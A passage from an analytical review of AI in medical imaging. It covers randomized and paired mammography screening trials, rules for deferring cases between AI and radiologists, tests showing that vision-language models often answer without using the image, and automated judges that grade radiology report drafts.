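This makes an increase of more than 20% unlikely, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The groups had 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ecancer reported that the method "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, while *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) correctly calls the difference nonsignificant. The 20% limit is a value judgment. An increase of 18% would mean about one more interval cancer per 3,200 women, which some programs might not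 accept. The trial didn't measure deaths, although its leader, Kristina Lång, told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for them.

The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it's harder to interpret than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers) that screening found, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Randomization should have put about as many cancers in each group, yet the AI group ended up with 65 more known ones. Chance may account for some of the gap, and the rest is presumably mostly cancers in the other group that are still undiagnosed. Some of those would turn up at the next screening, and some might never do harm. It's reassuring that each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts,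 the kind most likely to be harmless, and that most of the additional cancers in the AI group were small invasive ones.

### Where the gain came from

The AI group differed from the other group in the number of readers, the visible scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women. The trial tested these differences together, so it can't show which of them led to the additional cancers being found.

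Using fewer readers probably didn't increase the number of cancers found. It does explain the saved work, and the AI's scores explain why few cancers were missed as a result. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 244 cancers were found among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Of these, 208 were in mammograms that scored 10 and so had two readers. Only 36 were among the 92% of mammograms that one radiologist read. If a second reader would have found about 9% more, as in the English program, leaving that reader out meant missing three or four cancers.

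The scores and marks are better candidates. About one in 14 mammograms that scored 10 showed cancer, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores on purpose, hoping they would recall women more readily when cancer was likely and less readily when it was unlikely. That would counter the tendency to miss rare abnormalities. Hernström and colleagues also point to two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, that found only 4–5% more cancers with AI. In the Swedish study, radiologists saw the AI's output only at consensus meetings. This fits the idea that seeing the output while reading the mammograms matters, but the studies used different software.

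Practice may have helped as well. The gain was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% overall, which implies more than 50% among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use and trust the program, but a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

### Studies in Germany, Sweden, Spain and Britain

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, was larger than MASAI but not randomized, and two radiologists still read every mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe software that tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the spot and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

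Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software. Some used it for the mammograms tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest, which put more cancers in the comparison group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. After Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this behavior, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a relative difference of 17.6%. The adjustment is in the right direction, but it accounts for more than half of the estimated benefit.

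In PRAIM, radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. The other reader might have caught some of them, but the alerts could still explain much of the gain.

ScreenTrustCAD tested the second arrangement on 55,581 Swedish women. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram, and the radiologists didn't see the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that any mammogram above a set AI score went to a consensus discussion, even if both radiologists had passed it. The researchers could therefore count the cancers each pair of readers would have found. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, the AI and one radiologist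 found 261 cancers and the two radiologists found 250. The comparison is fair without randomization because both pairs read the same mammograms. But since all three readers checked every woman, the study can't show how many interval cancers would have followed screening by either pair alone, or how radiologists would read if they knew that no colleague was checking the same image.

A Spanish trial reported in March 2026 tested the third arrangement, also with a paired design. According to cancer.fr, 31,301 women had their mammograms assessed by both standard double reading and an AI strategy. The AI strategy counted low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy raised cancer detection by 15%, but also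 recalls by almost 15%. Counting a mammogram as normal can't detect a cancer, so the whole gain in detection must have come from the assisted reading of the remaining third.

| Study | Randomized? | Human readers with AI | How researchers identified cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Yes | One or two | Tissue samples, plus two years of follow-up |
| PRAIM | No, radiologists chose | Two | Tissue samples after recall, no interval cancers yet |
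| ScreenTrustCAD | No, same women | One | Cancers detected at screening |
| Spanish trial | No, same women | None or two | Cancers detected at screening |

*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much larger test of the second arrangement, now under way in Britain with 700,000 women at 30 sites. AI can also be used to select women for MRI. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, in which a program identified high-risk women among those with negative mammograms. "Early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who then had an MRI scan.

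### Choosing the reader with the lower expected cost

The fourth arrangement requires a rule for each case. Suppose that a share $p$ of women with a given AI score have cancer. Let $M$ be the cost of a missed cancer, $F$ the cost of a false recall and $R$ the cost of a radiologist's reading. If the AI would pass the mammogram, leaving the decision to it costs $pM$ on average. If it would recall the woman, the cost is $(1-p)F$. Now suppose that at this score radiologists miss a share $m$ of the cancers and recall a share $f$ of the healthy women. The expected cost of sending the case to a radiologist is

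$$p\,m\,M + (1-p)\,f\,F + R$$

The rule is to choose whichever is cheaper.

Suppose we count a false recall as a loss of 1, a missed cancer as 50 and a radiologist's reading as 0.05 (all invented numbers). Suppose also that 2% of women with a certain score have cancer, and that the AI wouldn't recall anyone with that score. Leaving the case to the AI then gives an expected loss of 0.02 × 50 = 1. A radiologist who misses a quarter of these cancers and recalls 10% of the healthy women gives an expected loss of 0.25 for missed cancers, 0.098 for false recalls and 0.05 for the reading, or about 0.40 in total, so the case should go to the radiologist. But if only one woman in 5,000 at that score has cancer, the expected loss from leaving the case to the AI is 0.01. That is less than the loss from the reading alone, so a reading wouldn't be worth the time even if the radiologist made no mistakes.

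The AI's uncertainty justifies sending a case to a radiologist only if radiologists do better than the AI on cases with the same score.

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns at which AI scores clinicians are more accurate than the AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, fitted it to past cases for which they had the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. Few cancers fall at any one score, so CoDoC smooths the data before making its estimates. It needs only the score from the AI, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product that it isn't allowed to alter.

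Dvijotham and colleagues developed the British version on 60,755 mammograms, 1,198 of them with cancer, and tested it on 25,856 other women, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. CoDoC either accepted the AI's answer or used the clinic's decision, reached by double reading and arbitration. Sensitivity was 68.3%, compared with 67.6% for double reading of every case, and specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1%. Human readings fell from 2.1 per case to 0.7. The paper reports 25% fewer false positives, though these specificities imply a reduction of about 20%.

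This study replayed past decisions. In a real clinic, radiologists would see only the cases that CoDoC sent them. Those cases would include a different share of cancers, and radiologists might read them differently.

The same paper shows that deferral helps little when radiologists aren't sufficiently more accurate than the AI at any range of its scores. The researchers tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that look for signs of tuberculosis, using chest films of 23,954 people in Bangladesh and a laboratory test of sputum as the reference standard. It reduced false positives for three of the programs. For the two strongest, even a rule fitted to the test answers themselves could barely improve on the AI alone. Other tasks are easier to divide. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis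 and the model at recognizing early liver scarring, and a combined system needed 74–92% fewer assessments by radiologists.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learned rules for assigning cases on 324 chest films with real radiologists' readings. Choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist gave 92.0% accuracy, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, which is suspiciously high. A rule based only on which finding was in question did just as well, so it must have sent every film to the same kind of reader for any given finding. Each kind of reader averaged about 92%, so their accuracy on individual findings would have to differ enormously to produce such a gain. The result also conflicts with Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that assisted radiologists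 are rarely the best choice.

### Should a radiologist look at every image?

The cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-founded a company that makes radiology AI, argue that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. They say that when the roles are merged, radiologists can ignore good advice from AI and trust bad advice. *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, in Radiology Business, lists their three models. AI can prepare the case before the radiologist reads it, the radiologist can read first and let AI draft the report, or AI and the radiologist can take different cases. Only the third model could leave some images unseen by any person.

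The best evidence for leaving low-risk images to AI is how few cancers radiologists find in them. In MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 mammograms with low-risk scores of 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues assume a speed of 50 mammograms an hour, which works out to about 100 hours of reading per cancer. By the European Commission's figures, a second reader finds an additional cancer for every 25 to 36 hours of reading. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal in PRAIM, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) describe a Norwegian analysis of past examinations in which a similar strategy cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had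 found.

Other radiologists want AI to take over the paperwork and leave the images to people. Blackstone (2026), in *AI Reads First*, attributes this view to William Boonn and Woojin Kim, who have founded their own company, and replies that "paperwork never missed a cancer." Blackstone's main evidence is the MASAI trial, but a radiologist read every mammogram in it. The trial therefore supports removing the second reader from most cases, but not removing a radiologist who is the only reader.

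MASAI also provides some of the best evidence for keeping that reader. Radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. Recalling all of them automatically would have added about 400 recalls. And 169 of the 1,110 recalls in the AI group were for symptoms that the women had reported, such as a lump, which a program can't take into account if its only input is the image. If a program cleared mammograms without a radiologist, these women would need another way to be recalled.

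In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group. That count may understate how many cancers the program missed, because radiologists in the comparison group found 25 among 107,164 such mammograms, nearly twice the rate. The numbers are small and radiologists chose which software to use, but the tag may have made some radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert.

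There is a strong case for dropping the second reader on low-risk mammograms. Dropping the only reader is promising but less well supported, because the evidence comes from one paired trial and from calculations using images that people did read. Longer follow-up of women whose mammograms the AI would have cleared could resolve much of the doubt, but not the question of who is responsible for a cancer that no person had a chance to see. Lång and colleagues consider the legal position of AI reading alone uncertain.

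### What a vision-language model lacks

The mammography programs all address one narrow question, whether a woman might have cancer and need more tests. A VLM's draft report covers many questions, so no single choice between a radiologist and the AI suits the whole report.

The programs also produce a score that developers can tune, though they have to keep adjusting it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one version of a program gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. Updating the software therefore changes which cases a fixed cutoff selects. When researchers installed Google's system at 12 British sites for *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the mammograms differed enough from earlier ones that the cutoff needed resetting.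 A VLM's text has no such score. Developers can derive one from many drafts, as Tanno and colleagues did, but they would still have to show that it tracks accuracy for each finding.

The record of outcomes is the hardest thing to replace. Screening programs have biopsies and cancer registries, which let developers learn how often cancer occurs at each score and how often radiologists miss it. No registry records every small pneumothorax, and a contested case may have no outcome to record. In its smallest American test, CoDoC had only 26 cancers to learn from. To collect 26 examples of a finding present in one film in 1,000, a hospital would need about 26,000 films with an independent test for each, and it would have to repeat this for every rare finding in the report.

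A hospital could start with one question, such as whether a film shows a pneumothorax. It could derive a score from the VLM's repeated drafts, check that score against same-day CT scans, and set a cutoff below which nobody double-checks the VLM's answer. A radiologist would still have to read the film for everything else, so this would save little work until the hospital had done the same for most of the findings that matter.

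## How vision-language models err on medical images

A radiologist who knows which mistakes to expect could check a VLM's drafts faster. Ordinary test scores are of only limited help in predicting those mistakes, because a model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image.

### Accuracy and confidence on hard cases

One of the hardest tests of these models is Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the second version, from 2026. In it, 16 models and a panel of radiologists reviewed 200 cases, and for each case they either gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 0 to 4 or answered "I don't know". The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

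The maximum works out to 10 points per case. A correct diagnosis at full confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one at full confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose a model gets 100 of the 200 cases right. If it gives every answer at full confidence, its gains and losses cancel and it scores zero. If it instead outputs "I don't know" for the 100 cases it got wrong, it scores 1,000, slightly more than the radiologists did.

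A fully confident answer is therefore worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. If lower confidence shrinks the gain and the loss equally, the best strategy is to answer with full confidence whenever the odds are better than even and to abstain otherwise. The score would then reward a model for knowing when to abstain, but not for expressing finer differences in confidence.

Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognizing which cases to hand to a person. Several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often, especially open-weight models (which anyone can download) and models trained for medicine. These two groups attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence.

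Accuracy has risen quickly. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists scored 83% on the first version's 50 cases and the best model scored 30%. Two months later, in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, the same team reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% to 57%, compared with 45% for radiology trainees. Specialist models are improving too. Mall and colleagues report that their own Harrison.Rad 1.5 was the only system they tested to pass a simulation of the FRCR, the British radiologists' fellowship exam.

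The first RadLE included only cases with a single, unambiguous diagnosis, so it couldn't show how models behave on contested ones.

### Right answers without the image

The text that comes with an image often gives away the answer. Test writers may ask mostly about findings that are present, and a patient's history may point to one diagnosis. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 175 questions chosen because they required the image. Four of five models answered 34% to 38% of them correctly without it, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In another experiment the paper cites, a misleading case description lowered one model's accuracy from 84% to 28%.

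The way to find out whether an answer depends on the image is to change the image and ask the same question again.

### Swapping one patient's film for another's

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest films. Five were VLMs, one was a conventional image classifier, and two were language models that received the question but no film.

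Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a film shows a pneumothorax. The researchers then replace the film with another patient's. In a same-label swap, the new film also shows a pneumothorax, so the answer should stay "yes". In an opposite-label swap, the new film shows none, so the answer should change to "no".

The researchers calculated two rates from the questions that each system had first answered correctly. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of answers that stayed the same after a same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that changed after an opposite-label swap. A perfect reader would score 100 on both. But a system that changes its answers at random would also have a fairly high OFR, so the researchers subtracted the changes that followed same-label swaps:

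$$\text{swap specificity premium} = \text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR})$$

| System | Accuracy, all questions | UAR | OFR | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 68.8% | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 65.0% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 58.2% | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-Med (7B) | 47.9% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 (119B) | 46.6% | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| MedGemma (27B), no film | 55.3% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

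LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model (VLM), answered "yes" whatever film it received. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about as often when a film was swapped for one with the same label as when it was swapped for one with the opposite label. The other three VLMs and the image classifier did use the film, but they kept about half of their correct answers after a swap to a film with the opposite label made those answers wrong.

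MedGemma without a film scored 55.3%, higher than two of the VLMs that had one, but only 3.3 percentage points above the 52.0% that answering "no" every time would have scored. When asked whether a finding was present, MedGemma without a film nearly always answered "yes", so it scored 91.8% on a group of questions where the finding was always present and 46.4% on a group where it was present about half the time. On the questions that required the film, the best VLM scored 10.4 percentage points higher than MedGemma without a film in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

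A model that keeps its answer after an opposite-label swap may have ignored the film, or it may have looked at the film and misread it. The premium equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one (in percentage points) on the replacement films, so a model that reads every film badly also gets a low premium. The swaps can clearly show that a model is ignoring the film only in extreme cases like LLaVA-Med. They also expose a habit of answering "yes", even when the original test contains few negative films.

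Two radiologists also read 200 of the original films, half of which had the finding in question. They scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%. By the same formula, the radiologists' premiums were 72 and 64, and the best system's was about 46. The systems that used the image were especially prone to false alarms, answering "yes" on 40% to 49% of the films without the finding. The radiologists had the advantage of larger images, 512 pixels wide compared with 224 for the systems. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the labels, which software extracted from old reports.

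Some of the questions asked whether a sentence from a report correctly described the film. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL did not have significantly better balanced accuracy on these questions than the language model without a film. Automated judges have to do much the same job, so this result suggests they may do it poorly.

Lotfinia and colleagues also placed a black rectangle over the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. The three VLMs that used the image then changed between 18% and 34% of their correct answers. These rates fell between those of the two radiologists, who changed 13% and 38% of their correct answers. The researchers had asked the radiologists to judge from the rest of the film, where some of the evidence often remained, and one of the radiologists considered only half of the marked regions accurate. Keeping an answer when the marked region is hidden is therefore weak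 evidence that a reader, human or machine, isn't using the image.

### Erasing the lesion

A swap replaces the whole patient, including any tubes, old scars and other diseases that may have influenced the answer. Gurram and colleagues changed only one area of each image. They used colonoscopy frames, chest films, breast ultrasounds, MRI scans and CT scans in which experts had outlined a lesion. Software erased the lesion by filling the outlined area with plausible tissue. As a control, it filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and left the lesion alone. The researchers then asked the same yes-or-no question about each version.

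They counted a lesion as denied if the model answered that it was absent or referred the decision to someone else. The evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) is

$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

A model that answers "absent" for 60% of lesions after erasure and 12% after the control edit has a gap of 0.48. A perfect reader would have a gap of 1 if the erasure removed all the evidence. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero, as does one that answers "absent" whenever an image looks edited.

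The researchers tested nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models were correct on 82.9% to 88.8% of images that contained the lesion. After the lesion was erased, they still reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of 219 images, and their gaps ranged from 0.269 to 0.470. Accuracy on the images with lesions barely predicted these differences between models.

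Some questions asked only whether the image showed an abnormality, so "yes" could be correct if it contained one other than the erased finding. When the question named the erased finding, the models still reported it on 37.7% to 53.5% of the images. Cautionary prompts, worked examples and the highest reasoning setting did not fix the problem in the three models tested with them.

When the researchers replaced the image with a plain gray one, none of the nine models reported a finding, and all asked for a better image. The models often reported a false finding when the question came with a picture of the right kind, so a test with blank images would have missed the problem.

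Erasing a finding can leave evidence of it, such as the shadow under a breast mass or the distortion around a brain tumor. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist therefore read 36 of the images with erased findings, mixed with other images, without knowing which were edited. They still saw the finding in 16. The nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%) on the 20 images that the two doctors judged free of it, and 64.6% of the time on the other 16.

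Leftover evidence therefore explains part of the result but probably not all of it. The check is still small. Each image had only one specialist, and for five of the 20 accepted images the specialist's answer was "cannot tell" rather than "no". These figures also don't estimate how often a model would invent a lesion in practice. A better guide is the set of unedited images without lesions, where the models reported a finding in 9.0% to 30.9%. (How often models invent findings in emergency chest reports is a matter for audits.)

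### A model trained on erased lesions

Gurram and colleagues then trained a small open-weight model, MedScope-4B, on erased, control-edited and lesion-free images. It did far better than the commercial models on the main test, and its accuracy on images with lesions was about the same. Its advantage shrank or disappeared on other images.

To test the model on unedited images, the researchers took pairs of frames from the same colonoscopy video, one with a polyp and one without. The natural gap is the share of frames without a polyp that the model classified as polyp-free, minus the share of frames with a polyp that it classified the same way. After seeing disappointing results on these pairs, the researchers trained a second version, MedScope-4B-N, whose training data also included unedited images.

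| Test | MedScope-4B | MedScope-4B-N | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test: erased lesions reported | 9.6% | 9.1% | 41.1% |
| Main test: lesion images correct | 84.9% | 84.7% | 87.4% |
| New datasets: erased lesions reported | 8.3% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| New datasets: lesion images correct | 47.6% | 60.7% | 74.1% |
| 103 unedited pairs: natural gap | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 116 pairs from another hospital: natural gap | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

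On the 103 unedited pairs, MedScope-4B did no better than the model it was built from. Training on erased lesions seems to have taught it to answer "absent" more readily, but not to find polyps. The second version did better on both sets of pairs, although its lead over Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance.

MedScope-4B did worst on pneumothorax, answering "absent" on all 48 films that showed one in the new datasets and on all 100 in a later test. The first stage of training included only four images of pneumothorax, and "absent" was the correct answer to 80% of the training questions that named it. The model may have learned to answer "absent" when a question named pneumothorax, the same kind of shortcut the researchers were trying to remove. But this can't be the whole explanation, because versions from earlier in training found 40% of pneumothoraces on sharper films.

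An overseer should therefore be wary when a developer reports a high score on a test after training the model on the kind of images the test uses. MedScope-4B's gap of 0.758 on the main test, by itself, would have made the model seem much better at reading images than its results on the unedited pairs showed.

### Which errors look human

Several of these errors resemble those people make because of what they expect to see. Radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare, and MedScope-4B missed every pneumothorax after training in which the usual answer was "absent". A model that reports a polyp after it has been erased from the image may be responding to surroundings in which polyps usually appear, though Gurram and colleagues did not identify the cause.

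People overcall in such tests too. Two trainee doctors read a sample of the same collection and reported a finding in 36% of their readings of lesion-free images. That rate was higher than any of the nine models had on the full set. The trainees' sample was small, and they may have expected most images to show something.

Written explanations contain other familiar errors. Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, tested 15 models on 1,089 published cases and identified five types of failure:

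- misperceiving the image
- describing something that isn't in it
- failing to combine the available information
- connecting the findings to the wrong disease
- settling on a diagnosis too early

Doctors make all of these mistakes too. But a label such as "settling too early" describes what the model wrote, and a model and a doctor can write similar text for different reasons.

Some machine errors have no plausible human counterpart. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to more than 2,500 questions in a row regardless of the film, which no radiologist would do. Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced the films with a photograph of a cat. A radiologist would surely notice this, even though radiologists can miss a gorilla in a CT scan. Gemma 4 usually responded that there was no chest in the picture, but the image classifier reported the finding in 84% of these tests.

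None of these experiments tested whether a VLM becomes more likely to miss a second abnormality after reporting a first, so it is unclear whether satisfaction of search affects models.

### Whether models and radiologists fail on the same cases

A radiologist who checks a model catches more of its errors if the two tend to fail on different images. Limited evidence suggests that their errors overlap somewhat.

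Lotfinia and colleagues chose 80 films, all with the finding present, based on how four of the systems had answered. Two radiologists found it in 59% and 74% of these films. The same two had found it in 90% and 86% of the 100 positive films in the ordinary set. Films that are hard for models thus seem to be harder for radiologists too, although the two sets may also have differed in their mix of findings.

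The trainee doctors' readings of the erased images show a similar pattern. The nine commercial models reported the finding 82% of the time when both trainees still saw it, and 26% of the time when neither did. Much of this overlap may be legitimate, because the trainees and the models could both have noticed real traces of the lesion.

Neither study gives a correlation between the model's errors and radiologists' errors that could be used in calculations for double reading. A hospital would have to measure it for each finding by having radiologists read the same films as the model without seeing its answers.

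Models share errors with one another. On 26 of the 288 unedited lesion-free images, at least seven of the nine commercial models reported a finding. If the models had made such errors independently at their actual rates, we would expect this on fewer than one image. Gurram and colleagues point out that some of these reports may be correct and the dataset's labels wrong. Agreement among the models can't show whether the reports or the labels are correct.

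### What a fluent explanation is worth

A VLM can give a correct answer with a flawed explanation. Gurram and colleagues cite a study in which physicians found flaws in the explanations for 35.5% of the correct answers given by GPT-4V, an early VLM, most often in its account of the image. A model's reasoning can also be largely right when its diagnosis is wrong. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5's reasoning contained about 60% of the facts in the reference reasoning, but its diagnosis was completely correct in only 34% of cases.

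Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 language models 169 text-only radiology questions and found no meaningful link between response length and correctness (*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*).

An explanation is still useful if an overseer can check part of it. In an example from Datta and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix in the lower right abdomen, in front of the psoas muscle, described it as swollen and surrounded by inflamed fat, and diagnosed appendicitis. A radiologist can look at that spot and confirm or reject each claim, but this doesn't show whether the claims led the model to its diagnosis.

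Working out why a model went wrong is even harder. When two radiologists classified 22 wrong or questionable answers by their likely cause, they chose the same category for only seven, about as many as would be expected by chance. An overseer who sorts a model's errors into "misperception" and "bad reasoning" can expect colleagues to sort them differently.

### What confidence and repeated answers are worth

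Models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. In the swap study, confidence, measured as the probability a system assigned to its chosen answer, averaged 81% to 98% on wrong answers. Among the systems that used the image, confidence was also lower on correct answers that changed when the researchers covered the marked region than on correct answers that didn't, by about 2 to 23 percentage points depending on the system. This difference may be partly mechanical, because a low-confidence "yes" is easier to change than a high-confidence one.

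Confidence can still help rank cases. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared films with and without the same finding, the systems that used the image generally gave a higher probability of "yes" to the films that showed it (area under the ROC curve 0.66 to 0.76). An overseer who has compared such scores with known outcomes can use them to decide which cases to check first, but shouldn't assume that an answer given with 95% confidence has a 95% chance of being right.

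Professionals who read medical images can be overconfident, just as models can. Gueta (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), describes an Israeli study in which professionals correctly diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays but remained very confident. A radiologist's confidence therefore doesn't make their diagnosis a safe reference standard for judging a confident model.

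Abstention is more useful than a stated percentage if a model abstains on the right cases. All nine commercial models responded to a blank image with a request for a better one, but they still reported many lesions that had been erased from other images. A model that abstains when it has no image therefore won't necessarily abstain when the image lacks the evidence for a finding.

Repeated runs show whether an answer is stable, not whether it is right. LLaVA-Med would give the same answer on every run. GPT-5's scores on the first RadLE were substantially consistent across three runs, although it averaged only 30%. Datta and colleagues compared scores rather than diagnoses, so two different wrong answers counted as consistent.

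Agreement among different models is somewhat better evidence, but it is easy to overrate. Farajiamiri and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the share of models that chose the most popular answer and the share that were correct. Much of this correlation follows from how the shares are defined, because they are identical whenever the most popular answer is right. When they gave all the models the same reference material, more models usually agreed on the right answer, but on 11 of the 169 questions more models agreed on a wrong one.

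Disagreement between a model's runs on the same film is more informative than agreement, as it is between radiologists. If two runs give opposite answers about whether the film shows a pneumothorax, a radiologist should look at it.

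## Automated judges and how to correct them with expert labels

Nobody has time to check every draft a VLM produces, so developers have other models grade them. These automated judges differ mainly in their inputs. One kind compares the draft with a radiologist's report on the same image (the reference report), another reads only the draft, and a third compares the draft with the image.

### Comparing a draft with a reference report

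*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of the first kind. Its example is a CT scan that a doctor ordered to rule out a clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologist reported no clot, moderate edema, moderate effusions on both sides, a mildly enlarged heart and worsening wear in the spine. The draft reported pneumonia, no edema, a small right effusion, a moderate left effusion, a mildly enlarged heart and an unchanged spine. It didn't mention clots.

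1. *Extraction.* A language model splits both reports into single findings, including normal ones, and rates each as critical, urgent, notable or routine. "No clot" is critical here because it answers the doctor's question.
2. *Matching.* The model groups findings that concern the same thing, even if they contradict each other. "Moderate edema" and "no edema" form a pair, so the contradiction counts as one error rather than as an omission plus an invention.
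3. *Grading.* Fixed rules compare details such as the side of the body, and the model grades others, such as severity and diagnosis. Each finding or group ends up as correct, partly correct, incorrect, missing or unsupported.

RadMatch then counts the three errors above the routine level: the missing statement about clots, the denied edema and the unsupported pneumonia. It leaves out the right effusion, which is partly correct, and the spine finding, which is routine.

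A radiologist can trace each error RadMatch counts to the findings behind it. Three radiologists checked 1,091 of its decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. They agreed less often with its severity grades, downgrading or dismissing 25 of 100 errors it had graded as significant.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, used a simpler method. They split both reports into findings and asked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, whether the other report supports, contradicts or doesn't address each finding. The score is the sum of the probabilities that findings are contradicted or not addressed. Asking seven questions instead of one made almost no difference. The Jev queries cost less than three cents per 100 pairs of reports.

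### Checking the text alone

A judge that reads only the report needs no reference, so a hospital can run it on everything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, tested one at two Chinese hospitals. At the first, two senior radiologists read the text of 95,582 reports and marked five kinds of error:

- a finding that appears in the description but not in the conclusion, or the reverse
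- a contradiction between the two
- the wrong side of the body
- a wrong or stray word
- a technical slip, such as centimeters for millimeters

The researchers tested five language models on the same 10,000 reports, then ran the best one, Qwen3, on the whole collection. Senior radiologists had already reviewed these reports as part of their routine work, but 4.6% still contained an error. Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of the reports it flagged were faulty. It was least reliable on contradictions, where about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

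Three other radiologists then searched 300 of the faulty reports. They found and correctly classified 45% to 67% of the errors, compared with 96% for Qwen3, which took about a tenth of the time. This comparison doesn't measure false alarms, since every report contained an error.

Proofreading of this kind seems well worth a few seconds of computing. But it misses errors that can't be detected from the text alone, such as an overlooked nodule or a fracture that the report consistently places on the wrong side.

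### Comparing a draft with the image

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, built a judge that needs only the chest film, the draft and the reason for the examination.

1. A VLM, MedGemma, answers two opposite questions about each of 69 findings: "Is it present?" and "Is the chest free of it?" RadRef averages the probability of "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. A model that tends to answer "yes" to everything therefore ends up near 50% rather than confidently wrong.
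2. A second VLM writes five descriptions of the film. If the share that mention a finding is higher than the probability from step 1, RadRef uses the share instead.
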